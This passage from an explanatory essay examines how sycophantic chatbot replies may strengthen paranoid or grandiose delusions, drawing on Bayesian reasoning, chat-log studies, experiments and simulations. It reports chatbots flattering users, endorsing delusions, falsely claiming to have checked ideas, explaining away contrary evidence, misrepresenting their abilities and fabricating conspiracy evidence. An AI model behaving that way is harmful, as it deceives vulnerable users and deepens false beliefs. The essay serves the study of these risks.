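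Most of this evidence suggests that people with paranoia or early psychosis make too little use of other people's views, or use them inflexibly. Exceptions include the experiment mentioned earlier, in which patients relied more than healthy people on someone's gaze. Relationships can also matter. Ward and Garety cite a study in which people with psychosis who had a caregiver were nearly three times as likely to be flexible about their delusions as those without one, and five times as likely if the caregiver was not critical or hostile. Caregivers may help people reconsider their beliefs, but people who can admit they are wrong may also find it easier to keep a good relationship.

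None of these experiments used a machine as the adviser. Whether people prone to paranoia would trust a machine more than a person depends on what makes them distrustful. If they fear other people's motives, they might not suspect a chatbot, which seems to have no reason to envy or harm them, and might give its agreement more weight than a friend's. If instead they see everything around them as unstable, as Hauke and colleagues' model implies, they should doubt the chatbot as well. Wellstein and colleagues' result is another reason for caution about the first possibility, because the high scorers saw hostile intent even when the rules of a game offered an innocent explanation. They might also see it in a chatbot's mistakes or in the company behind it.

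Delusions can also be grandiose rather than paranoid. Allan Brooks, for example, thought he had made a great discovery. People with grandiose ideas may not particularly distrust advisers, yet Ward and Garety report that inflexibility is more strongly associated with grandiose delusions than with persecutory ones. This suggests that something besides distrust also makes people hard to persuade.

### Agreement early and late in a delusion

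The safest assumption is that delusion-prone people without a diagnosis weigh a chatbot's reply much as anyone else does. They may still be at greater risk because they start from a higher prior, as in Batista and Griffiths's model. If users believe a chatbot is like the strict adviser described earlier, whose agreement multiplies the odds by 9, its agreement raises their confidence in an idea from 1 percent to 8 percent, or from 10 percent to 50 percent.

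A willingness to decide while unsure makes agreement most dangerous at the beginning. Suppose a patient and a healthy person are each 20 percent sure that their neighbors are spying on them, and the same endorsement raises both to 69 percent. By the thresholds from the quiz experiment, the patient could already accept the idea and stop looking for other explanations, while the healthy person would want to know a little more. Once someone has accepted the idea and no longer seeks evidence, further agreement has little effect through this bias.

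If early evidence counts most, the order of the replies also matters. Under the halving rule, an undecided person who hears a yes from a strict adviser becomes 90 percent sure, and a no from another strict adviser then lowers that only to 75 percent. Later objections, however many, would never bring them below 50 percent, just as later endorsements would never bring them above it if the no came first. On this account, what the chatbot says when the user first raises the idea could matter more than everything it says afterward. Brooks does not fit the rule well, since he gave up his belief after three weeks of praise.

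Unstable beliefs would have nearly the opposite effect. Someone who reacts too little to expected evidence and too much to surprises would become little more confident when a chatbot agreed for the tenth time, but one unexpected objection could change their mind. This would be closer to what happened to Brooks when Gemini contradicted ChatGPT. The change might not last, though, because the next surprising coincidence could reverse it.

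Once the belief is established, giving too little weight to new evidence protects it. Suppose a person is 90 percent sure of a delusion and gives every new reply half its proper weight in log-odds. A strict adviser's objection lowers their confidence to 75 percent, when it should have lowered it to 50. An endorsement raises it to 96 percent instead of 99. At this stage a chatbot does less harm by agreeing than by failing to disagree, and it would take two independent objections to bring the person's confidence down to 50 percent.

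Distrust of other people could give a chatbot's agreement more weight at both stages. Early on, a user who suspects friends and relatives of hiding something may bring the idea to the chatbot before anyone else can question it. Later, the same user may dismiss a doctor's objection as part of the plot. If the chatbot has agreed until then, the user might take its first objection more seriously than the doctor's, or might decide that the chatbot is part of the plot too.

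## Which chatbot replies confirm a belief most strongly

Chatbots usually do more than agree. ChatGPT also told Allan Brooks that his thinking was insightful and that he was not crazy, and it answered his brother's doubts at length. Some of these replies are stronger evidence than others, because users expect a chatbot to say some things to almost anyone and others only to someone who is right.

### A ranking derived from Bayes' rule

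Two hypothetical users are each 20 percent sure that a coworker is secretly reading their email. The trusting user assumes the chatbot is the strict adviser described earlier, which endorses 90 percent of true ideas and 10 percent of false ones. The wary user thinks it is equally likely to be that adviser or a flatterer that agrees with everything. The table shows the factor by which each kind of reply would multiply each user's odds, in order of its effect on the wary user. The ranking is derived from assumed figures, and nobody has measured these factors.

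| Kind of reply | Example | Trusting user | Wary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have checked the idea | "I compared the login times, and they match hers." | 90 | 9 |
| Explaining away counter-evidence | "IT found nothing because they are protecting her." | up to 4 | up to 4 |
| Supplying three new reasons | "She knew about the meeting, she sits near your desk, and she changed the subject." | 3.4 | 2.5 |
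| Standing by the verdict when asked about flattery | "I'm not flattering you. The pattern is real." | 1 | 1.9 |
| Bare agreement | "Yes, I think you're right." | 9 | 1.7 |
| Declaring the idea momentous | "You have exposed something that will shake the whole industry." | 10 | 1.15 |
| Assuring the user of their sanity | "You are not paranoid." | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Restating the idea in better words | "You are describing covert surveillance of your correspondence." | 1 | 1 |

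A chatbot's claim to have checked an idea confirms it most strongly because a false idea should fail a real test. The figures assume that an honest check passes 90 percent of true ideas and 1 percent of false ones. They also assume that the wary user expects a flattering chatbot to exaggerate but seldom to make up a test, and so puts the chance of it falsely reporting a successful check at only one in ten. But a language model can report a check it never made, and the claim then provides almost no evidence. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, describe a man who asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It replied that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis", then reported finding references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

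A reply that explains away counter-evidence cancels the likelihood ratio from that evidence. Suppose the company's IT department found no sign of spying, which divided the user's odds by 4. A fully convincing explanation of that finding multiplies the odds by 4, which only restores their earlier value. The explanation may also weaken future counter-evidence. Once the user believes that IT would hide the spying, a denial is equally likely whether or not the spying is real, so later denials don't change the odds.

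New reasons can strengthen a belief even when the user distrusts the chatbot's opinion, because the user can judge them separately. The table treats each reason like an item of evidence in Chandra and colleagues' model, which multiplies the odds of the belief by 1.5 if it comes from an impartial chatbot and by about 1.3 if it comes from one that picks true items to suit the user. Six reasons would multiply the odds by 11 for the trusting user and by 5.5 for the wary one. Invented details have the same effect if the user believes them. When the mother of the man with the receipt was angry that he had switched off a printer they shared, the chatbot reportedly treated this ordinary quarrel as evidence, calling her response "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

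A chatbot that stands by its verdict strengthens the user's belief indirectly, by seeming more trustworthy. A plain yes raises the wary user's belief from 20 percent to 30. The user then asks whether the chatbot is just flattering them, expecting an honest adviser to stand firm and a flatterer to do so only a quarter of the time. If the chatbot stands firm, belief rises to 45 percent, although the user has learned nothing new about the coworker. The user is wrong to expect a flatterer to back down, because people who ask this question often hope to hear no, so a denial pleases them too.

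When a chatbot calls an idea momentous, the effect depends heavily on how much the user trusts the chatbot. The strict adviser might say this of 5 percent of true ideas and 0.5 percent of false ones, so the trusting user gets slightly stronger evidence from it than from a plain yes. The wary user expects a flatterer to call about 30 percent of all ideas momentous, so for them it is very weak evidence.

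Reassurance about sanity is normally weak evidence that an idea is true, because most people with a mistaken idea are sane and an honest adviser would tell them so. In the table, an honest adviser is assumed to reassure 95 percent of people whose idea is true and 85 percent of people whose idea is false. But some users may think that either their idea is true or they are losing their mind. If they believe an honest adviser would reassure only 10 percent of people whose idea is false, "You are not paranoid" multiplies a trusting user's odds that the idea is true by 9.5, more than a plain "yes" would.

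When a chatbot restates a user's idea, the restatement is not evidence for the idea, because a chatbot can reword any idea whether or not it is true. The restatement strengthens the user's belief only if the user mistakes the polished version for a second opinion, as Anna does when Robert repeats her own view to her.

The replies also differ in their effect on trust. The wary user starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that the chatbot is honest. A plain yes lowers this estimate to 21 percent, because a flatterer is more likely to agree, and calling the idea momentous lowers it to 4 percent. If the chatbot says it has checked the idea, the estimate rises to 65 percent. If it gives a plain yes and then stands by that verdict, the estimate rises from 21 percent to 51 percent.

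Praise, reassurance and sympathetic summaries may do little to strengthen a belief directly, but they can lift the user's mood and make a conversation pleasant enough to continue. The user then gets more replies, including some that confirm the belief more strongly.

### How often chatbots give these replies

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking. In nine, the user had a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine included discussions of AI sentience. When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

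The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, and refined them to 28. These cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. The researchers then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. The threshold for counting a code as present was 7 for most codes and 9 for the more sensitive ones. To test the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched their majority view 77.9 percent of the time.

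The table lists the codes closest to the kinds of reply in the ranking. The rates are averages across the 19 users. The last column shows how many of the messages the model flagged in the test sample were also accepted by the human coders.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Confirmed by human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or endorsed the user's ideas, efforts or feelings | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
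| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated or summarized what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusional idea | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Said that other people admired or would admire the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Explained away counter-evidence | 2.7% | none flagged |

Praise and endorsement were clearly very common. The rates for grand significance and restatement are much less certain. If human coders accepted the same proportion of flagged messages in the full logs, both rates would be about 12 percent. But the human coders often disagreed with one another about grand significance, and Moore and colleagues suspect the model may identify restatement more accurately than the coders did.

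The coding scheme has no separate codes for replies that assure users they are sane, stand by a verdict or claim to have checked an idea. Some false claims of checking would count as misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities, but the same code would also cover a promise to keep information private or a claim to have touched the user.

The chatbots often combined several kinds of reply in one message. Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and told the user that it was unique and had grand implications. In one message, it told a user that their insight was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". A user who reads their idea in better words, with additions and praise, may give the whole message as much weight as its most convincing part.

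Chatbots rarely explained away contrary evidence, but a single instance can have a lasting effect. When a user's test failed to find a factor of a number, the chatbot replied that they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". Another user offered articles and the views of people they knew as evidence against AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress". Anyone who believes this will expect experts to deny the discovery, so the denials will not weaken the belief.

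The researchers also asked which messages came before long conversations. For each code, they compared how many messages remained after a message with that code and after one without it, at the same relative point in the conversation. After either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. It was also longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, misrepresented its abilities or said the user's ideas had grand significance.

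This fits the idea that some replies work mainly by keeping people talking, but it is weak evidence for it. Long conversations have more messages left at any given relative point than short ones do. A kind of message that appears mostly in long conversations will therefore seem to prolong them even if it has no effect. Moore and colleagues accept that such topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. Their sample also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so they cannot tell how often those users received the same replies. (A companion study of the same logs looks at how user and chatbot influence each other over time.)

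*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that included people with no reported harm. It used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That category covers both confirming a delusion and giving fabricated information, so the figure is not a rate of delusions.

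Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion and examined how the distortion arose. It arose most often through sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, meaning specific answers to questions that nobody could answer so exactly. Outright fabrication was rare. In the severe cases, the chatbot used phrases such as "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" and "you're not crazy". Many users asked for this validation and built on it. In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

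False precision may be more persuasive than ordinary agreement because a figure suggests that someone has calculated it. A user who is told that a theory is "87 percent likely" may treat the reply somewhat as if the chatbot had said it checked the theory, though the model may have calculated nothing.

A type of reply can be common without confirming a belief strongly. If Claude often validates people and rarely fabricates, validation can account for most distorted conversations even if a single fabrication does more damage than a single validating reply.

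Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who had clearly adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator or ending a relationship. They found this in 0.048 percent of conversations, and most of these users expressed no regret. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, actual harm was more common when the user treated the chatbot as an authority or was strongly attached to it. One would expect this if trust determines how much each reply affects the user's belief, though some users may have come to trust the chatbot because they already believed its claims.

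### Facts and flattery in experiments

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, compared different chatbot replies in three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, challenged them or had no special instructions. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment had 1,019 participants and used GPT-5 and three other topics.

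Talking with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with the challenging ones had the opposite effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes. Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, which made them more like the trusting user than the wary one in that respect.

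The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tests the ranking most directly because it separated chatbots that gave facts about the topic from chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. This supports ranking reasons above bare agreement, as the wary user does, even though participants did not seem wary. They may have thought a chatbot's opinion on gun control was no better than their own and counted only its facts as evidence. A user asking about a technical theory might give the chatbot's opinion more weight.

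In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasons, true or invented, can change a belief. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for the theory or against it. The table gives the average change in belief in the first three of their four studies.

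| Chatbot | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two studies, the chatbot was about as effective at promoting theories as at debunking them. Both effects were a little over one standard deviation of participants' initial ratings. Telling the chatbot to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds but left debunking nearly as effective. False claims therefore seem to account for much of the promotion effect, although the instruction may also have changed the arguments in other ways. The remaining effect of 4.6 points is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' argument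 that a chatbot can mislead by selecting true facts.

One participant's confidence that the government used aircraft trails to control people's behavior rose from 49 to 99 percent after GPT-4o endorsed the theory and supplied fabricated evidence. It fell to 10 percent after a second conversation corrected the false claims. In the first study, such corrections lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to below its starting level. However, the corrections came only minutes after belief had risen, and from the same kind of source that had raised it.

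Most people changed their minds much less than this. In the first study, belief rose from about 55 to about 69 when the chatbot argued for the theory. For someone who moved by that amount, the conversation multiplied the odds by about 1.8. It contained about 13 checkable claims relevant to the theory, so each claim multiplied the odds by only about 1.05. If each had multiplied them by 1.5, the figure used for each reason in the ranking, 13 claims would have multiplied the odds by almost 200. People evidently discount a chatbot's claims heavily, or realize that claims from one source are not independent. So the figures in the ranking are probably too high for an average person, although the order may still be right.

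In the first study, trust in generative AI also rose, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it debunked the theory. Participants thought the promoting chatbot was more collaborative than the debunking one and gave them more new information and better arguments. Unlike Rathje and colleagues' participants, they saw the two chatbots as about equally unbiased.

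The chatbot in these studies had instructions to persuade, so it would have argued for the theory whatever the participant said. A sycophantic chatbot would instead start from the user's own view. Current models may also refuse the task, as GPT-5.2 nearly always did.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tried to separate the effect of a chatbot's arguments from the effect of its agreeableness in spoken conversation. Their 616 British participants rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers either gave the chatbot no position or told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough.

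Opinions shifted toward the chatbot's position, and shifted more when that position was pro-feminist. They also became more pro-feminist when the chatbot had no assigned position. Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each of 452 conversations was sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot reinforced the participant's view or softened its disagreement until it no longer challenged them. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but it did affect how people experienced the conversation.

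This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding but gives it only limited support. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, which left few others to compare them with, and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. This design could easily have missed a moderate effect of sycophancy on opinions.

Another experiment separated agreement from flattery when people discussed self-driving cars. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Sun and Wang (2026) found that agreement without flattery raised trust in the AI but left attitudes toward the cars largely unchanged. The added trust could still affect beliefs later, if the user gives more weight to what the chatbot says next.

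The best evidence that validation itself can change a judgment comes from studies of disputes between people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted and preferred the sycophantic chatbots. The Decoder reports that a warm tone had no more effect on their judgments than a neutral one, which suggests that the chatbot's agreement mattered more than its friendliness.

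A verdict may have more influence here because people who ask whether they behaved badly are asking for an outside opinion, and few facts could settle the question. But a reply that takes someone's side can also give reasons, so the effect of agreement alone is hard to isolate. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the comparison was with a chatbot prompted to avoid sycophancy, so the results do not show whether users ended up worse off than they would have been without a chatbot.

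The same research shows that such a verdict is weak evidence that the user acted well. In a chart that The Decoder reproduces, humans approved 39 percent of the actions people described. The least approving of eleven AI models had an approval rate 38 percentage points higher, and the most approving had one 55 points higher. Suppose the human judgments were correct and the models approved every action that the humans approved. The least approving model would then also have approved 62 percent of the bad actions, and the most approving one 90 percent. Approval from the least approving model would multiply the odds that the user had acted well by about 1.6, and approval from the most approving one would multiply them by about 1.1.

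In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), a Reddit user recalls that ChatGPT validated every suspicion they had about a colleague and praised their bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided they had read too much into things. Another user found that ChatGPT kept defending incorrect information and admitted the mistake only after the user had Gemini check screenshots of the conversation. A chatbot's continued defense of a claim is therefore poor evidence that the claim is true.

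When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people enjoyed it less and found it less useful. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, so users may like some validation but tire of more. Lavish praise may also be easier for a wary user to recognize as flattery.

### Testing the ranking with people prone to delusion

None of these experiments compared different replies in people selected for proneness to delusion. Augustin and colleagues' review, based on a literature search in February 2026, lists eight key works, all of them theoretical papers, case reports or studies of chat logs rather than experiments of this kind. Augustin and colleagues suggest that mirrored language, personalized content and sycophancy combine to strengthen delusions, but they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

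Results from the general public may apply fairly well to some of the people at risk. Augustin and colleagues point out that when previously healthy people develop these delusions, the cause may be confirmation bias or social influence more than the disordered thinking of a psychotic illness. Delusion-prone people without a diagnosis also perform much like others on the beads task. If they weigh a chatbot's reasons as others do, differences in what they end up believing will come mostly from their starting beliefs. A conversation as persuasive as the average one in Costello and colleagues' first study would raise confidence in a belief from 5 percent to 9 percent, or from 20 percent to 31 percent.

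Sharma and colleagues found that the more vulnerable a user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have potential for harm, and the more often that potential led to signs of actual harm. But their measure of vulnerability covers bereavement, illness and other crises as well as mental health problems, so it cannot be used as a measure of proneness to delusion.

Two kinds of reply might affect delusion-prone people more than the ranking suggests. If someone has strange experiences and sees only two explanations, that the idea is true or that their mind is failing, reassurance that they are sane could be strong evidence for the idea. Explaining away contrary evidence could strengthen belief more in someone who already expects other people to deceive them, because a cover-up would seem more plausible. An experiment could test both predictions by giving people with high and low scores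 on the Peters Delusions Inventory one kind of reply at a time about the same ambiguous event. It would need to measure belief and trust in the chatbot separately after each reply, since a reply that raises only trust could still make the next one more persuasive.

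## Whether chatbots drive delusions or only echo them

Conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions, but someone who develops a delusion while using a chatbot might have developed it anyway. People who are becoming ill will talk about whatever preoccupies them, and a sycophantic chatbot will agree. The transcript may look the same whether the agreement made the belief worse or merely accompanied it. One hypothesis, mutual amplification, is that the user's belief draws agreement from the chatbot and the agreement strengthens the belief, so that some people develop a delusion they would otherwise have avoided, or a more severe one than they would otherwise have had. The rival hypothesis is that the delusion would have developed anyway and the chatbot supplied only its theme, as radio and television did for earlier patients.

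The two hypotheses disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe in a single case. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who became psychotic for the first time while using a chatbot. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) reports that her brother had died three years earlier and that she hoped the chatbot could bring him back in digital form. The chatbot told her, "You're at the edge of something." But she had also lost a lot of sleep and was taking a stimulant medication. Either can contribute to psychosis, and her doctors could not test what would have happened without the sleep loss, the medication or the chatbot.

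### Delusions about earlier technology

Technology has appeared in delusions for at least two centuries. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) starts its history with James Tilly Matthews, whose case dates from 1810. Matthews believed that an "air loom", a machine that ran on magnetically charged gases, was controlling him. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of outside influence and control became significantly more common after radio and television arrived.

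The internet followed the same pattern. An American clinic treated 228 people for psychosis between 2016 and 2024, and 104 of the 201 who had delusions had some about technology, such as hacked phones or coded messages online. The odds of having such a delusion rose by about 15 percent with each year of admission, enough to triple in eight years, but the estimate is imprecise and the true rise could be close to zero.

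Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity, meaning that the surrounding culture shapes what a delusion is about while the illness stays the same. Some patients who had never used a computer had delusions about the internet. Using the technology cannot have caused their delusions, and they had picked up the idea from the culture around them.

This history supports the view that chatbots only supply a theme, but less strongly than it first appears, because the records show how often technology came up among people who already had delusions, not whether more people became deluded. The share of delusions about radio would also have risen if radio had made a few extra people ill. Bokhari and colleagues also admit that pathoplasticity is hard to refute, since any new theme can be taken as confirmation. A fairer test would be to predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies,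 but nobody has done this.

A radio announcer reads the same words to every listener, so a man who hears a private message in the news has to supply the message himself. A chatbot does address its user, and its replies depend on what the user has just told it. Bokhari and colleagues accept that this responsiveness may, in some cases, help to shape the delusion as well as give it a subject.

### Language models playing the user

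*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, *Nature Mental Health*, 2026) sets out the case for mutual amplification. A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, and often on stored notes about the user. As a user expresses more paranoia, the text the chatbot works from becomes more paranoid, and its replies adapt. People who are lonely or socially anxious may also come to prefer the chatbot to human company, where they risk rejection, and so see less of anyone who might disagree. Two of the paper's authors had seen similar patterns among patients in British clinics.

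To test part of this, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations between an employee and a chatbot, each played by a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. At the start of each conversation, the employee's team had not invited them to lunch, and the employee wondered whether this was deliberate. The researchers prompted the first copy to show a given level of paranoia and the second to adopt one of six characters, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

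Paranoia in the chatbot's last message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (coefficient 0.374), and paranoia in the user's last message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next one (0.450). Both results held after the researchers adjusted for the pairing of characters, the stage of the conversation and the speaker's own earlier paranoia.

The simulation shows that a chatbot may drift toward a user's paranoia. Because the simulated employee was also a language model, it cannot show that a real person would drift toward the chatbot's. Language models tend to continue text with similar text, so each would influence the other even if real people ignored everything a chatbot told them. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

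A larger simulation has the same weakness, although it based its simulated users on real people's writing. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) used the Reddit histories of 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about paranoia, hallucinations, feelings of unreality and similar experiences. The comparison group had similar writing habits but posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. Given five posts by each person, a small language model imitated that person over 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled posts from the forums about psychosis-like experiences.

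With all three chatbots, the simulated forum users' scores rose by about 0.02 a turn, while the comparison group's fell by slightly more than 0.01. Language questioning whether reality is genuine tended to increase fastest. When the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score at each turn, the same simulated forum users' scores fell, which is good evidence that the chatbot's replies made the difference.

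But the language that changed came from a model imitating someone. Shimgekar and colleagues note that two language models in conversation may reinforce each other in ways that people would not, and that the score may partly reflect the topics of the original forums. Some of those topics, such as feeling detached from one's body, are not delusions. The researchers describe the conversations as stress tests of chatbots, which seems right. The tests can show how a chatbot behaves with a certain kind of user, and researchers can run thousands of them without putting anyone at risk.

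### Four paths of influence in real conversations

Ashish Mehta and colleagues looked for mutual amplification in real conversations. Their paper, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, covers 390,447 messages from 19 people's chat logs, nearly the same set in which Moore and colleagues classified the chatbots' replies. A language model labeled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

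Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one later. They allowed for four paths. The user can influence the chatbot, the chatbot can influence the user, and each can influence their own later messages. Every path has a strength, β, and a half-life, which is the number of turns it takes for half of the influence to fade. Turns are counted in messages from whoever is being influenced. The effect of one delusional message is

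change in log-odds after *n* turns = β × (1/2)^(*n* / half-life)

The effects of separate messages add up, and the total resets to zero with each new conversation. The table gives the average estimates. The two middle columns, which follow from the formula, show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that a later message is delusional. The last column shows the average influence accumulated along each path, in log-odds.

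| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | Odds of next message | Odds of third message | Average built-up influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. Chatbots had a weaker effect on users at first, but it faded more slowly and was larger after about two turns. The chatbots' own earlier messages had the greatest cumulative influence on what they said. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, those earlier messages had raised the odds of a delusional statement at least sevenfold. Users' own earlier messages had an effect that large in fewer than 3 percent of user messages.

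According to the average estimates, when a user makes one delusional remark in a conversation that has so far been ordinary, the chance that the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion rises from 7 to 21 percent. If the reply does endorse one and the user then drops the subject, the chance for the chatbot's next message is still 21 percent, mostly because of what the chatbot itself has just written. If that message also endorses a delusion, the chance for the one after it is 30 percent, even though the user has made only one delusional remark.

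The chatbot's endorsement also makes a user who has made a delusional remark more likely to make another. The chance of another in the user's next message is about 10 percent if the chatbot did not endorse the idea, and about 16 percent if it did.

A language model continues a text that includes its own earlier messages, so its replies should be somewhat consistent with them. The formal models of sycophancy leave this out. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot's reply depends only on new evidence and the opinion the user has just stated, so when a user voices doubt, the chatbot can validate it. A chatbot that had supported a delusion and kept to that position would instead defend the delusion. This may partly explain why ChatGPT reassured Allan Brooks more than 50 times, though he was probably also hoping for reassurance.

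Other research seems to point the opposite way. Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots abandon their answers too readily when users challenge them. Both findings could be true. A chatbot may give way to a user who insists that it is wrong and still continue in the same vein with one who does not, and people rarely argue against a theory they hope is right. (How developers might help a chatbot recover from its own mistakes is a question of design.)

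### What the order of messages can show

If chatbots only echo their users, a chatbot's messages should not help to predict what the user writes next, given what the user has already written. Mehta and colleagues tested this by removing the path from chatbot to user and refitting the model. The full model fitted significantly better (χ² = 2988 with 3 degrees of freedom, *p* < 0.001). The three degrees of freedom correspond to the removed path's average strength, its variation between people and its rate of decay.

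The χ² of 2988 is large partly because there is so much data. Averaged over the 180,921 messages that users sent, the improvement means that the full model gave the typical message a probability about 0.8 percent higher than the one-way model did (for example, 50.4 percent instead of 50). The test practically rules out chance as an explanation for the pattern, but it does not show that the chatbot accounts for much of what users wrote.

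This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both series predicts the second better than its own past does alone. Real causes usually pass this test, but things that aren't causes can pass it too. For example, a falling barometer improves a forecast based only on past weather, because barometers and storms both respond to air pressure, even though barometers don't cause storms.

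The user's state of mind could be the equivalent of air pressure in a chat log. Suppose a man has been awake for two nights and is becoming manic. He hints at a special mission, but too vaguely for the labeling model to count his message as delusional. The chatbot openly endorses the idea, and in his next message he announces the mission himself. The chatbot's message predicts his, even if he was about to announce the mission anyway.

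Errors in the labels make this more likely. Compared with the majority view of three human raters, the labeling model missed about one in five of the users' delusional messages, and about a third of the messages it flagged were not delusional. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the labels as correct. Such errors can make a real effect look weaker. They can also produce a false effect, because the chatbot's reply may reflect something in the user's previous message that the label missed.

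The labeling model's input also included the three messages before the one being labeled. This context helped with replies such as "Yes, exactly", which are unclear on their own, but it could have made neighboring labels agree more often than they should. Some of the apparent influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones may also be due to their shared topic. In a long discussion of a user's theory of faster-than-light travel, one message after another will endorse the theory, whether or not each endorsement makes the next more likely.

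Most of the 19 people came to the study through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and the others came through contacts in the media. This sample therefore favors cases in which the chatbot seemed influential. The results can show that mutual amplification is a plausible account of what happened to these 19 people, but not how common it is. Mehta and colleagues also modeled only endorsements, so their estimates don't cover what happened when a chatbot disagreed.

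An experiment would be better evidence, but trying to give people delusions would be unethical. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to López González. If the records show that symptoms began before the chatbot started endorsing the delusion, the chatbot cannot have started the illness, though it might still have made it worse.

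### Surveys and usage figures

If people at risk of psychosis use chatbots more heavily, any harmful effect would have more opportunity to occur. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and analyzed the answers of 952. On a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis and the distress they cause, 28 percent scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. That is far more than will ever develop psychosis. A high score only means that a clinical assessment is more likely to find a risk.

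People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. Among the 846 who had, the two groups used it differently.

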